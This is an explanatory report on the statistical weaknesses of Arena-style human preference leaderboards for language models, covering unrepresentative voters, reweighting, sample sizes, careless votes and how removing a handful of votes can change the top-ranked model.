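# Why human preference evaluations of language models are unreliable: unrepresentative sampling and shallow assessment

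## How people's votes become a ranking of models

Human preference evaluation compares large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by asking people which of two answers they prefer. A person writes a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the person picks a winner. This choice is called a pairwise preference vote. Given enough votes, a statistical model can estimate a score for each language model, and the language models are ranked by score. The best-known ranking comes from Arena, a public website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. In this report, lowercase "arena" means any voting site that works the same way.

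The method exists because much of what people ask of chatbots has no answer key. A program can mark a multiple-choice exam, but there is no correct answer against which it could mark a letter of condolence or a plan for a week in Lisbon. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), the site's founders, set out their method in *Chatbot Arena* and add two criticisms of fixed tests. Exam questions look little like the back-and-forth of real use, and a test that stays the same for years can leak into companies' training data. They classify evaluations by whether the questions are fixed or fresh, and by whether answers are judged against a known truth or by preference. Arena uses fresh questions and asks for preferences.

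### One vote from start to finish

Visitors to Arena type whatever they like, the site picks two models, and both answers appear side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". A visitor who cannot decide may continue the conversation. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of Arena's voters, lists the four buttons that end it: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names straight after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the names are hidden count towards the ranking, so votes from the site's other mode, in which visitors choose the two models themselves, are excluded. Chiang and colleagues also filtered out conversations that mentioned a model or a company by name, since the name could reveal which model was answering.

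People are asked to compare two answers instead of marking each out of ten because tens of thousands of strangers will not share a marking scheme. One person may give a seven to an answer that another would give a nine. Most people can say which of two answers they prefer, but their vote records only which answer won, not by how much or why.

A pile of votes is still no ranking. A model that has met mostly weak opponents will have a flattering win rate. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, deals with this by giving each competitor a single score and letting the gap between two scores fix the odds between them. If model A has score a and model B has score b, then

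P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

If two models have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of winning a vote. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score changes no prediction. Software searches for the scores that make the actual votes most probable.

Suppose A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, with no ties. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the gap in the formula's own units is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41. Leaderboards usually convert this to the scale used in chess, on which 400 points stand for odds of ten to one. The gap is then 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 70 points. The preference margin, meaning how far the winner's share lies above one half, is 10 percentage points. Now suppose B beats a third model, C, by the same 60 to 40. The formula multiplies the odds and predicts that A will beat C 69% of the time,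 with a gap of 141 points, even if no visitor ever compared A with C. This greatly reduces the number of comparisons needed to rank hundreds of models, but it assumes that all of them lie on one line from worse to better. If programmers prefer A to C and novelists prefer C to A, the formula cannot represent this, and the score blends the two groups' preferences according to how many votes each group cast.

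The same arithmetic shows how close the top of the table is. On 22 November 2026 the general text ranking of Arena (2026) put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,520. Seven points correspond to a win rate of 51%. The model in fifteenth place stood 34 points below the leader, which still means that the leader would win only 55% of their meetings. (These figures leave aside style control, an extension of the ranking model that estimates scores net of length and formatting.)

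Each score also has a margin of error. *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's announcement that it had released the leaderboard's code, gives an example based on a public set of votes. OpenAI's o3 scored 1,079, with a 95% confidence interval from 1,073 to 1,086. A version of ChatGPT scored one point lower with a nearly identical interval, so the two were too close to rank one above the other with confidence. For this reason, Arena now shows a "rank spread" beside each model's rank, giving the best and worst positions that are consistent with the intervals.

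The scores also depend on which models are paired, a choice visitors never see. Chiang and colleagues collected more votes on closely matched pairs, where an extra vote is most informative, then reweighted the votes so that every pairing counted equally in the final scores. Without such a correction, uneven numbers of comparisons can distort the scores. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a test of several rating systems on withheld votes. Bradley–Terry, which Arena has used since December 2023, could be accurate only when the models had similar numbers of comparisons. The newer Arena code includes a reweighting step for models with few comparisons.

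### Open sites, paid panels and working tools

Anyone can vote on an open site, so its voters are self-selected rather than recruited to match a wider group. This openness makes the data large and varied. By January 2024, Chiang and colleagues had gathered about 243,000 conversations from about 90,000 users. They compared this with Anthropic's HH, an earlier preference dataset of about 339,000 conversations from 143 people.

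In the second setting, paid annotators judge answers as a job or in a study. The organiser can decide who takes part and how long they must spend. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) paid 23,404 people in the United States and Britain £9 an hour to talk with two anonymous models at once about a topic of their choice. Participants had to exchange at least three messages with the models before judging them, and the median session took about 15 minutes. The researchers used a stratified sample, recruiting set numbers of people from groups defined by age, ethnicity, politics and country. They then reweighted the results so that each group counted in proportion to its share of the census population, a method called post-stratification.

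Votes can also come from a tool that people already use for other purposes. *LMArena* (Zhang, 2025), a company profile written for investors, describes Copilot Arena, a code editor add-on that offers a programmer two completions from unnamed models. The programmer votes by keeping the more useful one. The add-on shuffles the completions' positions, and it displays both at the same time so that a faster model gains no advantage. Programmers have a reason to choose carefully because they will use the code they pick, but this method only collects votes from programmers.

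### From a Berkeley project to a company

Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, doctoral students at the University of California, Berkeley, started Chatbot Arena with the professor Ion Stoica as a side project of the research collective LMSYS. *Arena (AI platform)*, an encyclopedia entry, dates the launch to 24 April 2023. The project moved to its own web address in September 2024, and LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) described the move as a graduation. By then people were calling it LMArena. According to Zhang, the project became a company in April 2025 and received its first investment, $100 million, the following month. LMArena began selling evaluations to businesses and AI developers in September 2025 and shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reported in June that annualised revenue had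 reached $100 million. UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation* reported that a later funding round valued the company at $3.1 billion.

The text ranking of 22 November 2026 was based on 9,241,799 votes and covered 427 models. In *$100M in eight months*, Angelopoulos counted more than 82 million votes across the whole platform, which also ranks models for images, video, search and web design. He gave no breakdown, so the smaller figure is the one to use for the text leaderboard.

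Developers cite the leaderboard when they present their models, and a high rank is a claim that buyers can easily understand. Arena's *How It Works* says that the site also shares some of its visitors' feedback with the companies that build the models. Those companies test unreleased versions on the site under code names, and LMArena has said that visitors' preferences have already changed how developers train models and which ones they release. Errors in the votes can therefore affect the models themselves as well as their rankings, because developers have a motive to build in more of whatever voters reward, even if voters reward it for poor reasons.

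### What a ranking claims, and what critics dispute

An evaluation's target population is the group whose preferences it is meant to describe, and Arena's own statements point to several. When it became a company, LMArena promised a leaderboard that would "faithfully reflect our community's preferences". That aim is modest and nearly true by construction, because the community is whoever votes. But Arena presents its text ranking with the question of which model is best at everyday chat, which concerns many more people than those who visit a testing site. Angelopoulos went further when he compared the site to a democracy and called voting "the mechanism that allows us to represent people". These broader claims depend more on how voters differ from everyone else.

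In measurement theory, a measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it captures what it claims to. A leaderboard is therefore reliable if fresh votes from similar visitors would give the same order. Arena conflates reliability with validity when it tells visitors that the more they vote, "the more reliable and representative the leaderboard becomes". More votes do make the scores more repeatable, since they narrow the error bars, but they don't make the leaderboard more representative if the extra voters resemble the old ones.

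Petrova and colleagues argue that open voting sites face three threats to validity. The first is unrepresentative sampling, because the voters are anonymous and self-selected. The second is superficial assessment depth, meaning how much a judge reads, tries out and checks before voting. On open sites, they say, people often vote after minimal interaction. The third is what they call single-metric reductionism, in which one vote reduces reasoning, tone, trustworthiness and everything else to a single number. All three authors work for Prolific, which sells access to paid research participants and could therefore profit from the remedy. This is a reason to examine their evidence closely, but it doesn't make their argument wrong.

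The three parts of this criticism are not equally well supported. Nobody disputes that Arena's voters select themselves, but this distorts a ranking only if the people who stay away would have voted differently, and that needs separate evidence. On depth, the founders' own figures give the critics some support. Conversations in the early Arena data averaged 1.3 turns, so at least about two in three ended after a single exchange. But the number of turns is a crude measure of depth, since someone can read one answer closely or skim six. Arena partly answers the objection to a single number by publishing separate rankings for different uses, such as search and web design. Within each use, though, a vote still combines accuracy with charm, whereas Petrova and colleagues asked their panel about four qualities separately, and then for an overall winner.

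People arguing about these rankings often confuse two complaints. The first is that the votes measure preference badly, because the wrong people voted or they voted in haste, and a better survey would have found that the target population prefers something else. The second is that people can prefer a false answer, so even a perfect survey would show only what they like, not what is correct.

A voter who asks for a spreadsheet formula might choose the tidier of two answers without trying either. If that formula gives a wrong total whenever a cell is blank, and the voter would have chosen the other answer after testing it, the vote does not reflect their considered preference. More time or a requirement to test the answer might have corrected it. Another voter might ask for an opinion on a business plan, read both replies carefully, and prefer the flattering one to the accurate one. This vote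 accurately records what the person wanted, so more time would not change it, but it is a poor guide to whether the plan will work. To find that out, an evaluator needs a check that does not depend on the voter's taste, such as a known answer, a test that the code must pass, or an expert in the field.

Arena's founders presented their site from the start as a measure of preference, so the second complaint applies less to the votes than to readers who assume the top-ranked model is the most accurate. Petrova and colleagues' panel ranked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro first when it stood thirteenth on HELM, a set of standardised tests of knowledge and reasoning. HELM's questions differ from those people ask in a chat, so the gap does not prove that the panel preferred wrong answers, but it does show that a reader who used one ranking in place of the other would have been badly misled.

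## What an unrepresentative group of voters does to a ranking

Self-selected voters can reverse a ranking when their preferences differ from those of other users. Suppose that 10% of chatbot users are enthusiasts who enjoy trying new models and voting on them. They prefer model A to model B 60% of the time, and everyone else prefers A 45% of the time. Among all users, A's share is 0.10 × 60% + 0.90 × 45%, or 46.5%, so B is more popular. But enthusiasts cast 80% of the votes on a public site. A's share of the votes there is 0.80 × 60% + 0.20 × 45%, or 57%, so the site ranks A first.

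On the leaderboard scale, the site shows A 49 points ahead when it should be 24 points behind. The order is wrong even though everyone in this example voted honestly and carefully. The numbers are invented, and the total error of 73 points is large, more than twice the gap between first and fifteenth place on Arena's text ranking. But a much smaller error could reorder models that close together.

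### The two conditions for bias

The site's error of 10.5 percentage points is the product of two differences. Enthusiasts' share of the votes is 70 points higher than their share of users, and their support for A is 15 points higher than everyone else's. Multiplying 0.70 by 0.15 gives 0.105. If either difference were zero, the error would be zero.

A ranking is biased only if groups of people differ both in what they prefer and in how likely they are to vote. If only left-handed people voted, the ranking would still be unbiased as long as they liked the same answers as everyone else. The same conditions apply to surveys that some people refuse to answer. *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?* (Little and Vartivarian, 2005) shows that correcting for a trait removes substantial bias only if the trait is related both to who responds and to what they answer.

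An unrepresentative group of voters can distort the comparison of some pairs of models and not others. If programmers cast too many of the votes, they might distort the comparison between models A and B, on which they disagree with other users, but not the one between C and D, on which they agree with them.

Prompts can bias a ranking in the same way as people. If coding questions made up 10% of real use but 80% of the votes, and A were better at coding but worse at the rest, the site's ranking would be wrong, just as it was with the enthusiasts. Recruiting a representative group of people would not necessarily fix this, because they may ask different questions in a study than they do in ordinary use. A retired teacher who uses a chatbot at home to draft letters might ask it about the Roman Empire when a researcher invites her to discuss anything she likes.

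Easy prompts also make models look more alike than they would on harder work. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), citing earlier work, reports that preference votes fall disproportionately on questions that are very easy or have an objective answer, and that ties on such questions reflect the question more than the models. If two models both correctly name the capital of Peru, voters have little reason to prefer either one. Many such prompts pull every win rate towards 50%.

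### Why more votes do not help

With 50 votes, the invented site would report 57% for A with a 95% confidence interval from about 43% to 71%. That interval is too wide to be much use, but it does contain the true value of 46.5%. With 1,000 votes the interval runs from 54% to 60%, and with 100,000 it runs from 56.7% to 57.3%. Both of these exclude the true value, because the extra votes narrow the interval without correcting the estimate. The statistics blog post *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) explains that the usual error bars show only sampling error, the chance variation in who took part, when they should show the total error.

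Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, calls this the big data paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." He also gives an exact formula for the error. Applied to A's share of the votes, it is

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population that voted, and σ is the standard deviation of preferences in the population. For a choice between two models, σ is √(p(1 − p)), where p is A's true share, and it is largest, at 0.5, when opinion is evenly split. The remaining term, ρ, is what Meng calls the data defect correlation. It is the correlation, across everyone in the population, between whether a person voted (1 if they did, 0 if they didn't) and which model they prefer (1 for A, 0 for B). It is positive if A's supporters are more likely to vote, and it averages zero if chance alone decides who votes.

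The formula holds however people came to vote, because it only rearranges the error. The voters' average minus the population's average equals the covariance of the two columns divided by f. Writing the covariance as a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations gives the three terms.

Suppose the invented site has a million potential users, and 1,000 of them vote once each. Then f is 0.001, the middle term is 31.6, σ is 0.499, and the error of 0.105 requires a ρ of only 0.0067. Most researchers would consider a correlation that small negligible. It arises here because about 1.2 in every thousand of A's supporters vote, compared with 0.8 in every thousand of B's.

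Meng converts the error into an effective sample size, the number of people chosen at random who would give an equally accurate answer on average. For the invented site this is about 23. Collecting 100,000 votes from the same mix of people would leave it at about 23, since the error would still be 10.5 points. For the 2016 American presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it to a large survey. With a correlation of that size, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as answers from 400 people chosen at random.

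Real surveys have gone wrong in this way. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India with official records from 2021. The larger survey, with a median of 25,000 answers, had an average error of 37% even after weighting, compared with 14% for the smaller one, which had about 2,700 people.

Nobody can calculate ρ from an arena's votes alone, because the data don't include the people who didn't vote. Pollsters can calculate it after an election, when the true result is known, but chatbot rankings have no such result to check against. The formula also assumes that the recorded answers are accurate, so it leaves out any error from hasty voting. It applies to averages, such as A's share against B. Meng calls the extension to other kinds of estimate an open problem, so the formula doesn't carry over directly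 to Bradley–Terry scores.

*Big data, big problems* (2021), a response to a study that had applied Meng's method to vaccination surveys, argues that the correlation does not show how useful a survey is for tracking trends. This objection is fair, and it applies to arenas too. If the same mix of people keeps voting and their biases don't change, a fall in A's share from 57% to 52% is still good evidence that A has lost ground. But a leaderboard also ranks A above B, and that ranking is correct only if A's true share is above 50%.

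### Reweighting the votes, and what it costs

If the site knows which voters are enthusiasts, it can correct the mix with post-stratification, the method Petrova and colleagues used to match their panel to the census. Each group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the votes. Enthusiasts get a weight of 10/80, or 0.125, and everyone else gets 90/20, or 4.5.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 votes come from enthusiasts and 200 from others, and the votes are reweighted to match a population that is 10% enthusiasts. Model A's 480 votes from enthusiasts then count as 60, and its 90 votes from the others count as 405. Its total is 465 out of 1,000, or 46.5%, which is the correct share for that population.

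Weighting the votes makes the estimate less precise, because nine-tenths of the result now depends on 200 of the 1,000 voters. The survey statistician Leslie Kish measured this loss by dividing the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is 1,000² / (800 × 0.125² + 200 × 4.5²), or about 246, so the 1,000 weighted votes carry about as much information as 246 equally weighted ones. The margin of error doubles from 3 points to 6. The corrected interval runs from about 40% to 53%, which includes 50%, so the site's operators can no longer be confident which model users prefer.

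Weighting is still useful despite this loss of precision. Bias had made the 1,000 raw votes equivalent to only about 23 random answers, and weighting raises this to about 246. Collecting more votes also becomes useful, because 10,000 from the same mix of voters would be equivalent to about 2,460. However, as *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out, Kish's number (246) counts only the precision lost to uneven weights, while Meng's (23) also counts selection bias. The figure of 246 is therefore accurate only if the weights have removed all of the bias. A site that published it without checking this would again be assuming that its votes were unbiased, though with wider error bars.

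Weighting can reduce random error as well as bias when group membership strongly predicts the vote. Little and Vartivarian show that Kish's rule works well when group membership barely predicts the vote, as in this example. The worst trait to weight by is one that affects who votes but is unrelated to preference. If people on phones vote less often but like the same models as everyone else, weighting for phone use adds noise and removes no bias.

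### What weighting cannot repair

In *Selection bias and models in nonprobability sampling* (2017), Andrew Mercer, a survey methodologist at the Pew Research Center, gives three conditions for a volunteer sample to be free of selection bias. The sample must include every kind of person with distinctive views, researchers must have measured every trait that affects both whether people take part and how they answer, and those traits must appear in the right proportions. Weighting corrects the proportions but cannot supply missing people or missing information.

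Weighting can't correct for a group with no voters. If no one over 75 votes, there is no vote to multiply. Little and Vartivarian discarded simulated samples with an empty group, but they note that in practice a researcher would probably merge some groups. Merging the over-75s with people in their sixties makes an estimate possible, but it assumes that the two groups agree. A group with three voters is little better, because those three would represent millions of people.

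Traits that nobody recorded are a more common problem for public arenas. *Adjustment for Biased Sampling Using NHANES Derived Propensity Weights* (2021) says that correcting a biased health survey requires data on any trait connected with selection, or a stand-in for it, from both the biased sample and a representative one. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public Arena dataset that gives the time, language and type of task for each vote, but not who cast it. An analyst could reweight the votes by language, but reweighting by age or enthusiasm for new technology would require data on those traits for both the voters and chatbot users in general.

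Weighting the right groups may still not correct the result, because volunteers can differ from non-volunteers within the same group. Suppose the 200 ordinary users who vote on the invented site are more adventurous than other ordinary users, and prefer A 55% of the time instead of 45%. The raw result is 59% and the weighted result is 55.5%, so A still wins even though the true figure is 46.5%. If those 200 preferred A 65% of the time, weighting would increase the error by moving the result from 61% to 64.5%. Little and Vartivarian warn that this can happen, and it could not be detected from the votes alone.

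Evidence from opinion research suggests that people who opt into surveys often differ from others in the same demographic group. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) checked surveys against 12 questions with known answers. After weighting, one opt-in survey had an average error of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for a survey based on random sampling. A more elaborate weighting method did no better, with an error of 9.1 points. Among people aged 18 to 29, it left an error of 13.2 points, compared with 2.9 in the random sample, so the wrong mix of ages cannot explain the error. Some of it may come from careless or false answers, which weighting would not remove either.

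Choosing respondents to resemble the population has the same limit. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) examines a survey of 60,000 Americans around the 2024 presidential election. The pollster had matched respondents to the adult population on traits such as gender and race, but in many states too few of them supported Trump. For estimating his vote, the 4,222 answers from Texas were only as accurate as about 19 random ones, and the 85 from Vermont were only as accurate as 12. Those figures include people who didn't vote, which exaggerates the problem somewhat, but the typical error was nearly as large among confirmed voters.

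Weighting sometimes works, and Mercer describes one such case. Before the 2012 presidential election, researchers polled users of the Xbox games console, of whom 93% were male and only 1% were 65 or over. After adjustment, their estimate was closer to the national vote than the average of conventional polls. They had asked respondents which party they identified with, which predicts votes very well, and they knew from a 2008 exit poll how common each answer was among voters. The sample was also so large that the 1% aged 65 or over came to about 3,400 people. An arena would need to find a trait that predicts taste in chatbots as well as party predicts votes, and to know how common that trait is among users. Age may be part of it, since Petrova and colleagues found larger differences by age than by ethnicity or politics, but Mercer cautions that "Demographics are probably not enough".

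### One score for groups that disagree

Even with a perfect sample, an evaluator must decide whether to give equal weight to each user or to each prompt. The figure of 46.5% counts every user once. Suppose enthusiasts, who use chatbots all day, send half of all prompts. If each prompt counts once instead, A's share is 0.50 × 60% + 0.50 × 45%, or 52.5%, and A wins. Both calculations are correct and use the same preferences. A company that wants to satisfy as many customers as possible should count users, and one that wants to produce as many good answers as possible should count prompts.

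An average may also describe no one. In another invented case, half of the users are programmers and half are novelists, and they compare three models:

| Result | Programmers | Novelists | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y preferred to X | 45% | 80% | 62.5% |
| Y preferred to Z | 80% | 45% | 62.5% |
| X preferred to Z | 83% | 17% | 50% |

Programmers like X best and novelists like Z best, but the combined ranking puts Y first by 89 points and ties the other two. Y is a sensible compromise for an employer who must buy one model for everybody, but a programmer or novelist who used the ranking to choose a model for themselves would pick the wrong one. The tie between X and Z is also misleading, because it suggests that voters are indifferent between them when both groups have a strong preference.

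Moondra and colleagues argue that Arena's overall ranking is a mixture of this kind, in which larger groups can outweigh smaller ones. They fitted separate rankings by language and type of task to about 89,000 decisive votes on 52 models. The top five models in the overall ranking moved by 5 to 14 places on average from one language family to another. Grok 4, one of the five, came last on prompts in Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. Some of this movement may reflect differences in the models' skill rather than in people's taste, since a model that writes clumsy Arabic should lose votes in Arabic. Either way, the overall score is a poor guide for someone choosing a model to use in Arabic.

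Moondra and colleagues' evidence for how much voters disagree is weaker. They included groups with as few as 50 votes, fewer than one per model, so chance alone could produce erratic rankings. They also report that most decisive votes are cancelled by an opposite vote on the same pair of models, but this happens whenever two models are close. If one model wins 57 of 100 votes, the 43 votes against it cancel 43 of the votes for it, so 86 votes cancel in total, even if all the voters have the same tastes and are merely inconsistent. They acknowledge that they cannot separate disagreement between people from inconsistency within one person, because the data do not identify voters.

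They propose replacing the single ranking with a small set. Five rankings together "cover" over 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking. A vote counts as covered if at least one ranking gave its winner a high enough chance of winning. Separate rankings are a reasonable idea, but this test is easy to pass. A ranking with wide gaps between its models and the reverse of that ranking would together cover every vote, so the 96% does not show that users fall into five types.

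## How many votes a ranking needs, and how few can change it

Even if voters matched the target population, chance could still put the wrong model first. Suppose users prefer model A to model B 56% of the time. If 100 randomly chosen users vote, B will win a majority about one time in ten. More votes make this mistake rarer, and the closer the two models are, the more votes are needed.

### Telling two models apart

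Before collecting votes, an evaluator has to choose two probabilities. One is the risk of reporting a difference between models that users like equally, which researchers usually set at 5%. The other is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, which statisticians call power and often set at 90%.

Suppose the true preference margin is d, so that the better model wins a share of 0.5 + d. When the models are close, the share in a sample of n votes has a standard error, or typical chance variation, of about 0.5/√n. To keep false alarms at 5%, the evaluator announces a winner only if the observed share is at least 1.96 standard errors from one half. To detect the difference 90% of the time, the true share must lie another 1.28 standard errors beyond that threshold. The margin must therefore equal 3.24 standard errors:

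d = 3.24 × 0.5 / √n

Solving for n gives

n = 3.24² / (4d²) ≈ 2.63 / d²

Lee (2026) applies this textbook formula to language models in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, a preprint by a single independent researcher. In Lee's example one model wins 56% of the votes, so d is 0.06 and the formula gives 2.63/0.0036, or about 731 votes. With 500 votes, which Lee treats as the upper end of a typical Arena budget for one pair, the chance of detecting the difference is about 77%. With 200 votes it is about 40%, so a test of that size will often find no significant difference even when users prefer one model.

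The 731 votes must all be decisive, because Lee discards ties. Ties are most common when models are close. Among the Arena pairs with margins of 0.10 or less, the median tie rate was 21%, so an evaluator would need about 930 votes to get 731 decisive ones.

Halving the margin between two models quadruples the number of votes needed to detect it. The top two models on Arena's text ranking are seven points apart, which corresponds to a 51% win rate for the leader. Detecting that difference would take about 26,000 votes between the two. The Bradley–Terry model can also compare them through shared opponents, but this takes more votes because the errors in two separate measurements add up. If the top two were compared only with other models of similar strength, each would need about 52,000 votes. Arena's 9.2 million text votes average about 43,000 per model, or only about 100 per possible pair.

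A rough ordering needs far fewer. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of speech synthesis in Indian languages, found that the order of five to seven systems was largely stable with 100 to 200 raters, although small gaps between scores were still uncertain.

Ranking more models also creates more chances for false differences. Fifteen models form 105 pairs, so even if users liked all fifteen equally, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about five false differences. In *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, Avelar Menendez (2026) proposes a method that ranks one model above another only where the votes support it, and otherwise leaves the order open. On a large set of human votes, the method could not separate many models that a simple list would have ranked one above the other.

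The formula also assumes that votes are independent. Lee checked whether votes on the same prompt were correlated and found almost no effect, but few prompts could show one, because more than 99.9% appeared only once for a given pair of models. Repeat votes by one person are a more likely source of correlation, since someone who dislikes long answers will probably dislike them every time. By Lee's calculation, detecting a 55% win rate takes 1,051 votes if they are independent, but no number of votes would be enough if every vote had a correlation of 0.001 with every other.

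### What careless votes do

The simplest model of a careless voter is a coin flip. Suppose attentive voters prefer A 56% of the time, but 30% of the votes come from people who pick at random. A's share falls to 0.70 × 56% + 0.30 × 50%, or 54.2%. Its margin over 50% shrinks from 6 percentage points to 4.2, and the number of votes needed rises from 731 to about 1,491. In general, if a fraction c of the votes are coin flips, the evaluator needs 1/(1 − c)² times as many votes. That is about 23% more if 10% of the votes are coin flips, and four times as many if half are.

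| A's share among attentive voters | Leaderboard gap | Decisive votes needed | Needed if 30% are coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70 points | 263 | 537 |
| 56% | 42 points | 731 | 1,491 |
| 55% | 35 points | 1,052 | 2,147 |
| 51% | 7 points | 26,300 | 53,700 |

Random votes make a ranking slower to settle but don't reverse it, because they help both models equally. Careless votes do more damage when they consistently favor one kind of answer. If the careless 30% of voters always choose the longer answer, and A's answer is longer in only 30% of its matchups with B, A's share of the vote is 0.70 × 56% + 0.30 × 30%, or 48.2%, and B moves ahead. The harm therefore depends on how careless voters choose as well as how many there are.

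Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tested how coin-flip votes change a real ranking. They took about 55,000 public Arena votes on 64 models, treated the resulting order as correct, and replaced 1%, 5% or 10% of the votes with random ones. They tracked three arbitrarily chosen models. With 10% random votes, Llama-2-13b-chat rose from 39th place to 34th, Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama-2-7b-chat stayed at 21st.

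A five-place move reflects how close the models are as much as it reflects the careless votes. Llama-2-13b-chat fell two places with 5% random labels and rose five with 10%, the kind of movement that chance produces among models with similar scores. The three models together appeared in fewer than 10% of the votes, so their scores were already imprecise. Zhao and colleagues report only one result for each setting; repeating the random draw many times would have shown how often a model moves five places. The experiment is good evidence that ranks in the middle of a long table are unstable, but weaker evidence that 10% careless voting would mislead someone comparing two models with a clear gap between them.

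Nobody knows how many real votes are careless, and Zhao and colleagues say they cannot estimate it. Disagreement with other voters does not reliably identify careless ones, because careful people disagree too. The researchers recruited four computer science students, gave them unlimited time, and asked them to judge answers to open questions such as how to improve the education system. The students compared four pairs of models on five qualities, including reasoning and organisation. Their agreement scores ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Four students are a small group, but they were motivated and had clear instructions, unlike most visitors to a voting site.

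A site that deleted minority votes would therefore delete many sincere ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing people's overall rankings of the models instead, since these tend to agree more than single votes do. They also argue that an even split among careful voters is useful information, because it shows that neither model is clearly better on that question. The trouble is that an even split among careless voters looks exactly the same in the data. (Deliberate vote manipulation is a separate threat, which calls for security measures as well as better statistics.)

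### How close the models are

Lee measured the margins for 34 pairs of models in Arena data, each with at least 200 decisive votes. Six of the pairs (17.6%) had a margin of 0.10 or less, with a median of 0.072, for which the formula gives about 506 votes. Across all 34 pairs, the median margin was 0.321, so the better model won about 82% of the votes and 26 votes would have been enough to detect the difference. This does not fit the claim in Lee's abstract that most comparisons have small margins and need far more votes than evaluators usually collect.

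But the abstract is more accurate about the top of a current leaderboard. Only 34 points separated first from fifteenth place on Arena's text ranking, so each of the 105 pairs among those models had a predicted margin below 0.05 and would need at least 1,100 direct votes. Votes easily separate strong models from weak ones, but buyers and developers mostly want to know which strong model is best.

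One possible remedy is to replace Arena visitors' prompts with questions chosen to expose differences between models. Lee argues that such curated tests "systematically induce larger margins" and so need fewer votes. MT-Bench, for example, has 80 two-part questions on subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and writing. Its human votes come from 58 judges, mostly graduate students, who compared six models.

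Lee's own figures do not support this:

| Measure | Arena | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Number of model pairs | 34 | 15 |
| Median margin | 0.321 | 0.285 |
| Margin exceeded by 90% of pairs | 0.082 | 0.047 |
| Pairs with a margin of 0.10 or less | 17.6% | 20.0% |
| Votes needed for a typical pair in that group | 506 | 1,878 |

MT-Bench has smaller margins and slightly more near-ties than Arena. The samples are small and the confidence intervals overlap widely, so this difference is not reliable evidence against curated prompts. The interval for the median margin runs from 0.216 to 0.371 on Arena and from 0.181 to 0.403 on MT-Bench. The two sets also contain different pairs of models, so the margins may reflect which models were compared.

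Lee also found that differences were easier to detect on MT-Bench in samples of exactly 100 votes per pair, but the sample counts suggest that this test used about three times as many Arena pairs as the table does. When Lee compared the same pairs of models on both, results varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt on Arena. This comparison is fairer, but nearly every Arena prompt had only one vote for a given pair. A prompt with one vote has a win rate of either 0% or 100%, so ordinary disagreement between voters looks like a difference between prompts. MT-Bench has several votes per question, which averages out some of that disagreement. This could explain at least part of the 1.5-fold difference.

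Lee's paper shows that steering votes towards the most informative kinds of prompt has limited value. When differences between models are spread thinly over many kinds of prompt, Lee proves that no way of dividing up the votes does much better than following the natural mix. When a few kinds of prompt account for most of the difference, a short first round of voting can find them, and the remaining votes can then go to those prompts. In a replay of real votes, this method gave no benefit on Arena and raised the average detection rate on MT-Bench from 6.7% to 8.1%. Steering votes also changes what they measure, because a comparison decided on mathematics questions no longer shows how the models compare in ordinary use. Harder, better-chosen questions may plausibly still separate models more clearly, but Lee's paper does not establish this.

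Margins can also be small when voters are able to try out the answers. On BigCodeArena, where people can run the code before choosing, 27 of 66 model pairs (41%) had margins of 0.10 or less. Lee contrasts this with Arena's 17.6%, but the BigCodeArena figure includes pairs with as few as ten votes. With ten votes, the standard error is about 0.16, larger than the 0.10 margin that defines a near-tie, so the two percentages are not comparable.

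### Removing a handful of votes

Another way to test a ranking is to ask how few deleted votes would change its leader. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. Trying every combination is impossible because there are more than 10¹⁹⁴ ways to choose 57 votes from 57,000, according to MIT's *Study* (2026), a news release about the work.

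For each vote, the researchers calculated how much the gap between two models' scores would change if that vote counted slightly less. They sorted the votes by this effect, deleted those that did most to keep the leader ahead, and fitted the Bradley–Terry model again to the remaining votes, which confirmed every change of leader they report. The calculation starts with the pairs of models with the closest scores and takes under three minutes on a personal computer for about 50,000 votes. This method can miss a smaller set of votes that would also change the leader, so the true minimum may be lower.

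Upsets influence a ranking the most. If the ranking gives a leading model a 90% chance of beating a weak opponent, a loss moves the leader's score nine times as far as a win does. Deleting one such loss can therefore change the score as much as deleting several expected results.

| Data | Deletions that changed the leader | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | 2 of 57,477 votes | 0.003% |
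| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 games | 0.015% |
| Arena, images | 28 of 29,845 votes | 0.09% |
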